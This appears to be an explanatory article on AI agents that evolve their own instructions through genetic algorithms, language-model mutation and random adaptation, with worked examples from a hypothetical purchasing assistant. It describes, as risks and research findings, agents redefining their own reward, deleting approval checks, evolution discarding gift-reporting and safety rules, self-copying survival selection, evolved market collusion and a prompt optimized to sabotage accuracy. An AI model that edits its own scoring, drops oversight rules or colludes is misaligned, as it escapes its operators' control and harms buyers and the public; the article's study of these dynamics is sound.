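# How an AI can change its own high-level instructions through genetic algorithms and random adaptation

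## What it means for an AI to rewrite its own instructions

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as e-mail, a browser or a command line. Most agents today run on a large language model. People steer an agent with single requests, such as "order forty chairs", and with high-level instructions, which are the goals, rules and strategies that apply across many tasks. People normally write the high-level instructions before the agent starts work, but in some systems the agent's own operation can change them afterwards. Researchers call an agent self-evolving when its actions, and the feedback on them, update parts of the agent and so change its later behavior. Several methods for this come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches for good solutions by varying candidates, often at random, and copying the ones that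 do well.

Suppose a company runs a purchasing assistant whose system prompt, the text the language model receives before every request, has ten lines. Four lines state the job and the spending limit, and the software prevents the assistant from changing them. The other six give advice about how to buy, and the assistant may revise them every Friday, once the week's invoices are in. These six lines are the system's editable part, which is the term for any component that the system's own operation can change. The fixed part includes the four protected lines, the underlying model and the bookkeeping that measures savings.

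People already use agents that can rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's chat apps, stores the agent's character in a text file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* lists values and boundaries, instructs the agent to tell the user about any change to the file, and ends with "This file is yours to evolve". Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several of these agents, and its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the file as the "closest thing to a constitution" in the setup. Long-term memory and operating rules are in separate files. All of these files are plain text that the agent can read and edit.

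### Where high-level instructions can sit

A change to a system prompt or a written constitution is the easiest to read. Anyone can compare the old and new versions and restore the old wording. Predicting how the new wording will affect the AI's behavior is harder, and usually someone has to test it.

Memory consists of notes that the agent stores and retrieves later. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) treats changes to prompts and to memory as largely interchangeable, since both end up in the text that the model reads before it acts. Work on prompts concerns how to phrase instructions, while work on memory concerns what to store, forget and retrieve. A note such as "Supplier K has never missed a deadline" looks like a fact, but if the agent retrieves it before every order, it works as an instruction to buy from K. A person can read any single note, but a store of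 ten thousand is much harder to understand because the agent's behavior depends on which notes it retrieves for a given task.

The reward function is the formula or program that turns results into a score. It may be only a few lines long, so a change to it is easy to read, but its effect is easy to underestimate. If the assistant could redefine "savings" as the discount from the supplier's list price, every later revision would be scored against a different goal while the prompt still looked the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes such evaluators, along with the update procedure itself, among the things a self-improving system may be able to modify.

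The program code around the model assembles the prompt, calls the tools and determines, for instance, which orders need a manager's approval. A programmer can read changes to this code, but a deleted approval check may be hard to spot among thousands of lines.

The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read a change to them directly. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to prompts and memory as discrete and reversible, but says no one can precisely roll back a change to weights. The claim about weights is slightly too strong, because an operator who saved the old weights can load them again. The difficulty is removing one lesson from the weights while keeping the others.

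### The loop

Whatever the editable part is, the methods share a cycle: propose a change, try it, score the result, then keep the change or discard it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one turn of the cycle as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ (theta) is the current state of everything editable. Shao and colleagues list the model, memory, tools and workflow, but for the purchasing assistant θ is just six lines of text. The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of what the agent observed and did, such as the quotes it requested and the orders it placed. The feedback r can come from the environment, such as the week's savings, or from the agent's critique of its own work. The function f turns these three inputs into θ′, the next version, where a version is one complete state of the editable part. The output of each turn becomes the input of the next, so θ₁ leads to θ₂, θ₂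 to θ₃, and so on.

For example, in week seven the assistant might change the instruction "ask three suppliers for a quote" to "ask five". If savings then rise from $1,700 to $1,900, the acceptance rule, the test that decides whether a proposed change stays, compares the two figures and keeps the new instruction. That decision might be wrong, because savings could have risen by chance that week.

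A rule that accepts a change only if it raises the score can reject useful changes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe an agent whose web searches keep failing. It edits its own code to log more detail about each search. The searches still fail, so the score stays the same and the rule would reject the edit. But the log would let the agent find the fault (a date in the wrong format) and fix it a round later.

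Eight of the first 26 methods in Zhou and colleagues' alphabetical catalogue keep every change without a separate acceptance check, though most of the eight still receive some outside feedback. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) examines what happens without any feedback. Language models repeatedly rewrote documents in which experts had explained how to do a job, with no task, run or judgment to guide them, and agents then used the results. Every model did worse with the rewritten documents on every benchmark, with an average loss of 15 points on SkillsBench after thirty rounds. Even when each rewrite looked like tidying, the process pulled the text towards what the model would have written from the topic alone, first removing what the expert knew and the model did not. Restoring that knowledge recovered much of the loss in performance.

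The function f can also change. Lin and colleagues note that parts of f can belong to θ, as when a program can rewrite the code that proposes its next changes.

### A genetic algorithm, worked by hand

A genetic algorithm applies the loop to a population, a set of versions that exist side by side. Each version has a fitness, the score that determines how many descendants it has. Selection copies the fitter versions more often. Crossover makes a new version from pieces of two or more existing ones. Mutation changes a single version. The change is traditionally random, but in newer systems a language model often writes it.

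Stochastic adaptation needs only one agent. Part of the agent changes at random, and a rule determines whether the change is kept or undone. For example, the purchasing assistant could delete or restore one random line of its instructions each Friday, then undo the change if savings fell.

A genetic algorithm is easier to apply to a prompt that is coded as a string of bits. Zaroual, Carucci and colleagues assembled prompts from short components in *Evolutionary System-Prompt Optimization for LLM Agents in Competitive Market Simulations*. Each component had one bit, with 1 switching it on and 0 switching it off. The assistant's six editable lines can be coded the same way. The effects below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and a prompt with all six lines off saves $1,000 a week.

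| Bit | Line in the prompt | Effect on weekly savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask at least three suppliers for a quote | +$600 |
| 2 | Combine small orders | +$300 |
| 3 | Take the first offer under budget | −$500 |
| 4 | Report any gift from a supplier | none |
| 5 | Open each message with a greeting | none |
| 6 | Pay early where that earns a discount | +$400 |

The process starts with four random versions of the instructions. The breeding scheme comes from *Genetic Algorithms*, an article by Holland, the computer scientist who devised the method. The higher-ranking strings mate, and their offspring replace the lowest-ranking ones, so the population stays the same size.

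| Population | Versions and weekly savings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 101100, $1,100; B 010011, $1,700; C 100010, $1,600; D 001101, $900 | $1,325 |
| After generation 1 | B 010011, $1,700; C 100010, $1,600; E 010010, $1,300; F 100011, $2,000 | $1,650 |
| After generation 2 | B 010011, $1,700; F 100011, $2,000; G 110011, $2,300; H 000111, $1,400 | $1,850 |

In generation 1, B and C score best and become parents. A random cut falls after the third bit. E gets the first half of B and the second half of C, and F gets the other two halves. E and F replace A and D. In generation 2, the parents are F and B, and the cut falls after the first bit. G gets the first bit of F and the rest of B, which gives it all three useful lines and leaves out the harmful one. None of the 64 possible prompts can score higher. H gets the remaining bits, 000011, and then a mutation flips its fourth bit to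 1.

Lines 4 and 5 do not affect savings, and each was on in two of the four starting versions. One generation later, no version tells the assistant to report gifts, and every version tells it to open with a greeting. The gift rule disappeared because the two prompts that contained it also happened to contain the harmful line 3, and selection removed them. The mutation in H restores the rule, but H has the lowest score in its population, so the next round of breeding removes it again. Because the rule does not affect savings, selecting for savings will not preserve it, even if the company cares a great deal about gifts.

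The order of the lines also affects which ones stay together. A six-bit string has five places to cut, so a random cut separates two neighboring lines one time in five and always separates the first line from the last. Holland called a group of bits that sit close together a compact building block, and these groups are the most likely to pass through crossover intact.

Zaroual and colleagues evolved prompts for firms run by a language model in a simulated market. Firms repeatedly chose a price and a quality, consumers favored good quality for the money with some randomness, and cumulative profit was the only measure of fitness. All the prompts of a generation competed in the same market, so a prompt's success depended partly on its rivals. With eight components, the algorithm reliably settled on stable prompts that a person could interpret. It still worked with fourteen, some of them neutral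 and some deliberately harmful. Harmful components disappeared quickly. Neutral ones became more or less common by chance for a while, then dropped out as the population converged on the best prompts. The evolved firms earned substantially more than firms with unoptimized prompts and beat competitors that followed simple fixed rules. When the researchers made the language model's output more random, the results became less stable, probably because profit then depended less on the prompt and more on luck.

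These search spaces are small, with 256 possible prompts for eight switches and 16,384 for fourteen. A person had written every component sentence in advance, so the algorithm could choose among instructions but could not invent one. Even so, a profit score does not restrict how the profit is made. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes a related simulation of markets with two sellers, in which a language model repeatedly refined the strategic guidance that the sellers shared, and the sellers arrived at stable collusion.

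### Three degrees of external direction

People sometimes describe such systems as changing "without external direction". The phrase can mean three quite different things.

In the mildest case, people decide how the AI's instructions are scored. Nobody tells the purchasing assistant which lines to rewrite, but the company scores it on savings, measured from invoices. The company therefore sets the direction of the changes, even if no employee ever reads the prompt.

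In other systems the agent judges itself. The assistant might read its own log on Friday, decide that it bought well and edit the prompt accordingly. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents that improve themselves, identifies the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that the loop can reinforce errors instead of removing them when the generator and the evaluator share biases. An OpenClaw agent that updates its character file as it sees fit is close to this case, and its template does not even require a score.

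Finally, selection may depend only on survival, with no score. For example, purchasing agents might pay for their own computing time out of their earnings, copy themselves when they have a surplus, and stop when the money runs out. Instructions that help an agent keep running and copying itself would become common, whether or not they help a buyer.

The usual definitions of "self-evolving" differ on whether survival alone is enough to qualify. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for agents that modify themselves with the explicit objective of better future performance, which excludes a pure contest of survival. Lin and colleagues also require some direction, but they accept an implicit signal such as selection pressure. They exclude a system that merely appends every interaction to its memory.

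*CARE* reports a taxonomy that separates human supervision from the question of who sets the score. Self-improvement is bounded when each update is judged against fixed external criteria, and open-ended when the system can also modify the process by which it improves. In either case, people may review every update, oversee an automatic process, or take no part. The purchasing assistant could run unsupervised for a year and still be bounded, as long as its updates were judged against fixed external criteria.

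Most working systems use a score that people fixed. Of those first 26 methods in the catalogue of Zhou and colleagues, 24 use outside feedback, such as a benchmark, a data set with known answers or a program that runs tests, though 15 of the 24 also use a model's judgments. The other two rely on a language model's feedback alone. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that, in a large group of systems that evolve their memory or skills, the outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes "remain largely fixed". Gao and colleagues call full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". There are therefore many results from systems with a fixed score, but they are weak evidence about what an agent would become if it set its own score or had none.

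### Turing's child machine and Holland's strings

The comparison with evolution is as old as the field. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine's structure would act as its hereditary material, changes to that structure would be mutations, and the experimenter's judgment would take the place of natural selection. Turing expected this to be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a suitable mutation instead of waiting for a random one. He still recommended a random element because he saw learning as a search with many acceptable answers, and a systematic search may have to get through a long stretch that contains none.

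Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental and only temporarily valid, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. His distinction is close to the division between a fixed and an editable part. He added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behavior to some extent.

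Holland developed the genetic algorithm in the mid-1960s. By his account, earlier attempts had done poorly because they relied on mutation and neglected mating. Holland (1992), the later edition of the book that set out the theory, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats crossing-over ahead of mutation. Holland's article gives mutation a minor role, with about one symbol in 10,000 flipping, mainly to stop the population from becoming uniform. Holland's strings could already represent rules of behavior. In what he named a classifier system, each string codes a condition and an action, and fitness can be anything from game payoff to business profitability. He needed strings because random edits break ordinary program text; mutating a FORTRAN program, he observed, would in most cases not produce a program at all. A language model can rewrite a sentence or a function and usually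 leave it working, so the same kind of search can now operate on instructions in plain English.

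## Evolving a population of written instructions

A genetic algorithm that uses a language model to make changes can start from one plain sentence and produce instructions that no person wrote. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) credits a system called EvoPrompt with pioneering this approach. In EvoPrompt, a language model carried out both mutation and crossover, which worked far better than randomly editing characters. Three algorithms, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, show how the method developed. They differ mainly in what the model reads before it proposes a change and in how the algorithm chooses which versions to use for producing new ones.

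### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves instructions for answering test questions, such as the school math problems in the GSM8K collection. Each member of its population of 50 contains two task-prompts, which the language model receives along with the question, and one mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting task-prompts.

A run begins with a human-written problem description. For GSM8K it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program draws a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style" at random from handwritten lists and joins them to the description. The model's continuation of this text becomes a task-prompt. The first generation included one task-prompt with an instruction to make a diagram of the problem and another with an instruction not to use words in the answer.

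Mutation then follows the formula

P′ = LLM(M + P)

P is the parent task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, and the plus sign means that the program puts one text after the other. The model's reply, P′, is the child. In one GSM8K run the description picked up the phrase "without using a calculator", and a later child put the whole sentence into the first person ("I would solve ..."). Mutation-prompts change in much the same way:

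M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is the fixed sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately applies M′, the new rewriting instruction, to the task-prompt in the same bundle, so the resulting task-prompt's score also tests M′.

In each two-way tournament, the program draws two bundles, scores each on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Each generation pairs off all 50 bundles, so 25 are overwritten. Because 100 questions is a small sample, the worse prompt can win by chance. Suppose one prompt would get 82% of all possible questions right and its opponent 80%. If each is scored on its own random 100 questions, the worse prompt wins about one tournament in three. Weaker versions therefore stay in the population longer, which slows the search but also keeps some variety.

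Each time the program makes a child, it picks at random from nine mutation operators, which fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation writes a new task-prompt, either from one parent or from the problem description alone.
- Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of existing prompts and asks it to continue the list.
- Hypermutation changes the mutation-prompt and then uses it.
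- Lamarckian mutation gives the model worked solutions that reached the right answer and asks what the instruction must have been.
- Crossover and shuffling swap in a task-prompt from another bundle, or replace some of the worked examples that a bundle may carry.

Fernando and colleagues included the direct operator that uses only the problem description as a safeguard for runs in which evolution diverges. The program gives the model the original description followed by the words "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new task-prompt. This child comes directly from the description a person wrote, however far the rest of the population has moved from it. One of the hypermutation operators also combines the description with a random thinking style to write a new mutation-prompt. On GSM8K, it had the highest success rate of all the operators, with 42% of its children beating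 their parents, compared with 12% for direct mutation.

Returning to the problem description only helps if the description is right. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, with questions such as what kind of building uses a revolving door as a security measure. But its problem description begins "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", which looks like a copying error. Both of the task-prompts that evolved from it still call the questions math problems. They scored 85.4%, higher than every other method in the comparison, so there was little selection pressure to remove the mistake.

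Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on the math benchmark GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for a rival method, OPRO, which used the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Promptbreeder's winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, which gives almost no instruction and doesn't indicate that the task is math. It won because PaLM 2, the Google model that answered the questions, happened to do well with it. The tournament selects prompts for their effect on a particular model, which may have little to do with what the words mean to a person.

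When a bundle also included worked examples, the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. The best pair for one set of addition and subtraction problems was "The mutant" and "mutant", and for another set the first prompt was a pair of dates. Fernando and colleagues explain that the worked examples affected the score more than the task-prompts did. The neutral lines in the purchasing assistant's prompt drifted in the same way. On a harder language task, recognizing hate speech, the evolved instructions stayed long and readable. Two detailed prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction that a person had designed.

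There is less evidence that Promptbreeder invented better ways of mutating. The best mutation-prompt in one GSM8K run, which improved its task-prompt 24% of the time, is H in British spelling. Of the six most successful mutation-prompts in that run, four are handwritten sentences from the program or near copies of them. The self-referential operators do help, since removing any of them lowered the score in nearly every test. But in the GSM8K run, much of what Promptbreeder did was select good sentences that people had already written.

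### GEPA

In Promptbreeder's ordinary mutations, the model that rewrites a prompt does not see which questions the prompt got wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give it that record. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) works on AI systems with one or more prompts and leaves the weights alone. One turn of its loop goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a parent from the pool of versions so far, and picks one of the parent's prompts to revise.
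2. It runs the parent on three training examples and records the inputs, the model's reasoning and output, the score, and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads the current prompt and this record, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. The child runs on the same three examples. If it does not beat its parent there, the algorithm discards it.
5. A child that passes joins the pool, and the algorithm scores it on a larger validation set.

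Three examples are a weak test, but they take little compute, and a child that passes by luck will usually score poorly on the larger set.

In one of the test tasks, a trusted model has to turn a user's private question into a request that a more powerful outside model can answer without learning who the user is. The score combines the quality of the answer with how much personal information leaks. The parent prompt was little more than one sentence asking for a privacy-preserving request, and it scored 82.26. Its child listed the details to leave out or generalize, including names, dates, locations and web addresses, and scored 90.99. The next version added course codes and a rule to say when a character is fictional (94.44). Another added client names and confidential business details (94.67). Most of the gain came from the first revision, and later ones added more special cases.

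The reflecting model had instructions to copy "niche and domain specific" facts from the examples into the prompt, because the assistant might not have them later. In the privacy task, this led to a later prompt that bans any repetition of personal information but illustrates the ban with what appears to be a real person's full name, presumably from a training question. The score measured leaks only in the outgoing requests, so it did not count the name in the prompt.

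GEPA's other main component is how it chooses parents. An algorithm that always breeds from the version with the best average tends to get stuck, using up its trials on small changes to one strategy. GEPA instead records which versions score best on each validation example. From these, it removes any version that another dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which that version scores best. Versions that no other version dominates form what economists call a Pareto front, though GEPA keeps only those that also score best on at least one example.

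The made-up scores below apply the rule to four versions of the purchasing assistant's prompt.

| Version | Chairs | Laptops | Paper | Catering | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 75 | 3 in 4 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 1 in 4 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 65 | none |
| D | 80 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 80 | none |

A leads or ties on three orders and B leads on one. C ties for the best score on chairs, but A dominates it. B has a mediocre average, but the rule keeps it in the breeding pool because it contains something useful about catering that A lacks. D has the best average but doesn't lead on any order, so it never becomes a parent, although GEPA would return it as the final answer if the search stopped here. With a few hundred validation examples instead of four, a version as good as D would almost certainly lead on some of them.

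Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The unimproved system averaged 48.84. The average rose to 54.89 when they always bred from the best version, 53.95 when they kept the best four, and 61.28 with GEPA's rule. Nothing else in the algorithm changed, so the difference is good evidence that keeping specialists helps.

The main comparison is with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights toward behavior that earned a higher score. Over six tasks with Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 45.23 to 48.91 with reinforcement learning and to 54.85 with GEPA. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task, and GEPA used an average of 3,936. GEPA spent most of its runs validating child prompts and far fewer learning from mistakes. The paper's figure of "35x fewer" comes from a test of following exact format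 instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs.

GEPA lost to reinforcement learning on one of the six tasks, the American math competition AIME 2025, where it scored 32% against 38%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Across all six tasks, GEPA gets more information per run, because its reflecting model reads written feedback, such as which documents the system failed to find, while reinforcement learning gets a number. Agrawal and colleagues would say that using this feedback is the point of the method, but it means GEPA's advantage should shrink on tasks where nobody can supply useful written feedback.

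The evolved prompts are less tied to one model than "SOLUTION" might suggest. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, another company's model, by nine points. These prompts contain explicit advice about the task, which any capable model can use.

### Evolutionary System Prompt Learning

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) changes prompts and weights together. Each system prompt in the population is a list of strategic rules. In every round, the model makes five attempts at each of ten problems under each of three system prompts, or 150 attempts in all. Reinforcement learning uses the results to adjust the weights. The evolutionary part then uses the same attempts to revise the prompts, so it needs no extra trial runs.

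Only the prompt with the best average in the round gets a mutated child. A reference model, whose weights stay fixed, summarizes each attempt under that prompt, noting which rules the attempt used and where it went wrong. It then compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, skipping problems that the model always or never solved. It may propose up to two edits for each remaining problem, and a final step combines the proposals from all ten problems into one revision, merging rules that overlap. Each rule is limited to 32 words.

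The revision is a text diff, a list of changes such as "add this rule" or "replace that one", which a program applies to the parent. Lines that the diff does not mention pass to the child unchanged. Promptbreeder and GEPA instead have the model rewrite the whole prompt, so a detail can get lost each time. Zhang and colleagues chose small edits partly for this reason, and partly because the model is learning to work under these prompts while they change.

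On average, one round in five also produces a child by crossover. The algorithm builds a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each problem, and each cell holds the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose the best prompt overall solved a counting problem in one of five attempts, and another prompt solved it in four. The reference model is given the problems on which each prompt did best, judges whether each success came from a particular rule or from luck, and writes the useful rules into the best prompt. This method takes account of each parent's strengths, unlike a random cut.

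Comparing prompts from different rounds is harder than in GEPA. A prompt that scored 60% last week and one that scores 65% today were tested on different problems and with different model weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each round as a match and use only the ranking of the prompts within it. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, converts these rankings into two numbers for each prompt: a mean μ (mu), which estimates its skill, and σ (sigma), the uncertainty of that estimate. Prompts in a new population start at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. After a match between two such prompts, the winner's μ would be about 29.4 and the loser's about 20.6, and σ would fall to about 7.2 for both. A mutated child inherits its parent's μ, with σ increased to √(σ² + 1).

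The probability that a prompt takes part in a round is proportional to

exp((μ + λσ)/T)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much uncertainty raises a prompt's score, and Zhang and colleagues use λ = 2. The temperature T sets how strongly selection favors high scores. An example might include an established prompt with μ = 29 and σ = 1.5, its newly created child, and an unrelated prompt with a lower but less certain rating.

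| Prompt | μ | σ | μ + 2σ | Chance with T = 1 | Chance with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established prompt | 29 | 1.50 | 32.0 | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Its child | 29 | 1.80 | 32.6 | 57.3% | 38.3% |
| Unrelated prompt | 25 | 3.00 | 31.0 | 11.5% | 27.8% |

These are the chances for a single draw. The child is the most likely choice, although nobody has tested it yet. Without the bonus for uncertainty (λ = 0) and with T = 1, the child and its parent would each have a chance of about 49.5%, and the unrelated prompt would have less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues simplified the rule in their runs. They considered only the ten newest prompts, always including the one with the highest μ + 2σ and picking the other two at random. An older prompt could no longer be a parent, however good it was, so its rules survived only in its descendants.

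In most of the tests, the system trained on older competition problems and then attempted newer or harder ones. For example, it trained only on past AIME problems before attempting BeyondAIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's. HMMT is another math competition, and the search task has questions that take several searches to answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2025 | Search |
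|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 40.0 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 34.0 |
| Training alone | 38.8 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 44.2 |
| Both together | 45.1 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 48.6 |

The untrained model scored 36.5 on BeyondAIME. Evolution alone added 3.5 points, training alone added 2.3, and the combination added 8.6. Training alone had made only five attempts per problem instead of fifteen, but when Zhang and colleagues gave it fifteen, it reached 39.2, so the extra attempts do not explain the combination's larger gain. Three repeats of the combined method averaged 44.8, with little variation, though most of the other figures come from single runs. Evolving the prompts first and then training was less effective, scoring 58.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 60.6 when the two ran together.

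Crossover contributed little. Adding it lowered the BeyondAIME score from 45.1 to 44.5 and raised the HMMT score from 51.6 to 52.7. GEPA's version of crossover, which combines prompts from two lines of descent, helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly and made Qwen3 8B worse. Holland gave crossover a larger role than mutation, but his mutations were random. Mutations based on an analysis of failures find good rules more often, which may make crossover less useful.

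The prompts changed in substance as well as in wording. For the search task, the starting prompt described an assistant that solves tasks with a Wikipedia search tool and told it to think, search and think again. The evolved prompt says the assistant's only job is to find an exact phrase in an authoritative source. The assistant must predict the phrase and include it in the search query. It may count a result as verified only if the phrase appears word for word on an approved kind of site, and after two failed searches it must answer "Not found". No person wrote this definition of the job, which suits a test with short factual answers and improved the score. The test would not necessarily reveal the definition's weaknesses. The approved sites include every address ending in .org, which almost anyone can register, and including the expected answer in the query may favor pages that support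 that answer.

Some evolved rules were wrong. One was a method for finding the largest number that divides every value of a certain kind of polynomial. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, it gives 12 instead of 24, because it accounts for two of the factors being even but not for one of them always being divisible by four. Zhang and colleagues observe that such rules can still help with problem-solving, which is presumably why they survived selection. They also point out that a person can read and correct such a rule. Someone has to notice the error first, though, and here that took a mathematical argument.

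### Mutation by a language model

Traditional mutation doesn't depend on how a version performed, so only selection separates good changes from bad ones. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes language models as "semantic mutation operators", which propose revisions to a candidate based on feedback about it. The method works on programs as well as prompts. The paper's own system, CoCoEvolve, also lets the model search the history of the whole run. The model can look up which earlier version solved a task, or which change restored a lost ability. In one case, a mutation based on the parent alone made no progress, and CoCoEvolve succeeded after finding the missing evidence in the history. Its largest gains came on problems where the search had been stuck for a long time.

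People can also request the size of a mutation in words. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) uses four mutation prompts that ask for changes ranging from small to large. In its example of a small change, a search through "types of plants", with "shrub" as its best word so far, narrows to "woody plants". Flipping a bit doesn't give this control, since one flip might remove a greeting and another the rule about asking three suppliers. However, the model may not make a change of the requested size, so people still need to measure the difference between parent and child.

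A drawback of informed mutation is that the model's own habits affect every generation. When Fernando and colleagues showed the model a list of prompts with their scores, it seemed unable to interpret the scores and copied prompts from the list. It also tended to imitate the last entry. They sorted one list from worst to best so that the model would imitate the better prompts, but the new prompts then resembled the last entry too closely. They then told the model, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst, which seemed to make the new prompts more varied.

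Random mutation has no preferred direction, so its errors tend to cancel out over many generations. But a model's biases push the same way each time and can add up, as they did when models repeatedly rewrote the expert documents in Chen's experiments. GEPA and the system of Zhang and colleagues use failures to guide changes, but failures guide only the parts of the prompt that affect the score. For example, a random flip is as likely to restore the purchasing assistant's rule about reporting gifts as to delete it. A language model that revises the prompt after studying lost savings might delete the rule to make the prompt shorter, and no record of a failed purchase would lead it to write the rule back.

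Zhang and colleagues tried letting the model in training edit the prompts, so the editor itself changed during training. The results were consistently worse than with the fixed reference model, whose editing habits stay constant. They had more trouble with the editor drawing wrong conclusions, which later rounds or a person had to correct, than with prompts becoming too similar. They list the safety of such self-rewriting as an open question.

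### Who sets the direction

In all three algorithms, people chose the scoring method and the search could not change it. Fernando and colleagues state that Promptbreeder invents new ways of making mutants but not of judging them. They also report that when a model receives only its own output as input, the text either drifts or gets stuck repeating itself.

GEPA had improved prompts on six tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues showed how much its results depend on the score by reversing it. They used GEPA to search for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition math, on condition that the prompt did not contradict the task and still contained everything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt mixes trivia with the normal instructions, mentioning that honey never spoils, giving the length of the Nile and describing how dolphins sleep. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from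 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer. A person skimming the prompt would have noticed only some irrelevant facts.

A company that runs such a search on a live product therefore has to protect whatever the score leaves out. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system in which customer support prompts evolve through selection, crossover and mutation. The system treats the company's business rules as constraints rather than as part of the objective. Before each round of selection, it removes any prompt that violates a rule or sets that prompt's fitness to zero, so the prompt leaves no descendants however well it performs otherwise. The paper says this preserves the required behavior "by construction". That claim is too strong, because a language model can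 receive a rule and still fail to follow it, and a check can miss a violation. But such a filter would have kept the gift rule in the purchasing assistant's prompt if someone had included it in the list of rules.

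## Random change in a single agent

A single agent has no rivals, so its changes depend on an acceptance rule based on its present state or its past. Under the simplest rule, the agent checks only whether something is wrong now, and under the most elaborate, it keeps reconsidering every change it has made.

### The homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s to show how a machine could adapt without a plan. It had four electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Every unit sent current to the other three, and the currents it received turned its own magnet. Depending on the settings, the magnets either returned to the center after a small push or kept moving until they were far to one side.

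Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, which controlled the strength and direction of incoming current. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. Together, the four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. While a magnet stayed within about 45 degrees of the center, its switch did not move. If the magnet went past that limit, the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. The magnets represented what Ashby called essential variables, quantities that an animal must keep within bounds to survive.

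In one test, Ashby made a stable unit unstable by reversing a connection. A switch then changed the unit's setting, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch passed through three settings that failed before it stopped at one that worked. Nobody had specified that setting, and the failed ones had not brought the machine any closer to it.

Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber, so they had to move together. The machine became unstable, went through new settings and became stable again. When he removed the fiber, it became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fiber in place. The machine had adapted to a condition Ashby hadn't thought of when he built it.

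Suppose the purchasing assistant follows the same rule, redrawing all six editable lines at random whenever weekly savings fall below $1,500. With the effects given earlier, 28 of the 64 possible prompts save at least $1,500, so the assistant needs a little over two draws on average to find one. Only four of the 28 save the maximum, and eight still tell the assistant to take the first offer under budget. Half of the 28 contain the rule about reporting gifts. The assistant keeps the first acceptable prompt it draws until savings drop again, so chance determines whether it reports gifts, possibly for years.

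The limits determine which behavior such a machine settles on. If someone moves them, the same random search settles on a different one. Ashby also noted that an observer who can see the magnets but not the switches will think the machine changes its behavior spontaneously.

### Simulated annealing

Hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, uses slightly more of the past. As with the agent that logged its failed web searches, it can reject a change that pays off only in combination with another. Simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of metal, gets around this by sometimes accepting a worse version. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that lowers the score with probability

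exp(−loss/T)

The temperature T starts high and falls as the search goes on. If a change lowers the score by 0.05, such as five percentage points of accuracy, the probability of accepting it is about 37% at T = 0.05 and 0.7% at T = 0.01.

Suppose one of the assistant's lines is "Do not buy from suppliers with unsafe factories", and following it lowers the score by 0.05. Deleting the line raises the score, so the rule always accepts the deletion. It accepts restoring the line only 37% of the time at the higher temperature and 0.7% at the lower one. If a random process keeps proposing to delete or restore the line, the share of time the line is in the prompt settles at the values below.

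| Cost of the instruction | Share of time present at T = 0.05 | Share of time present at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 27% |
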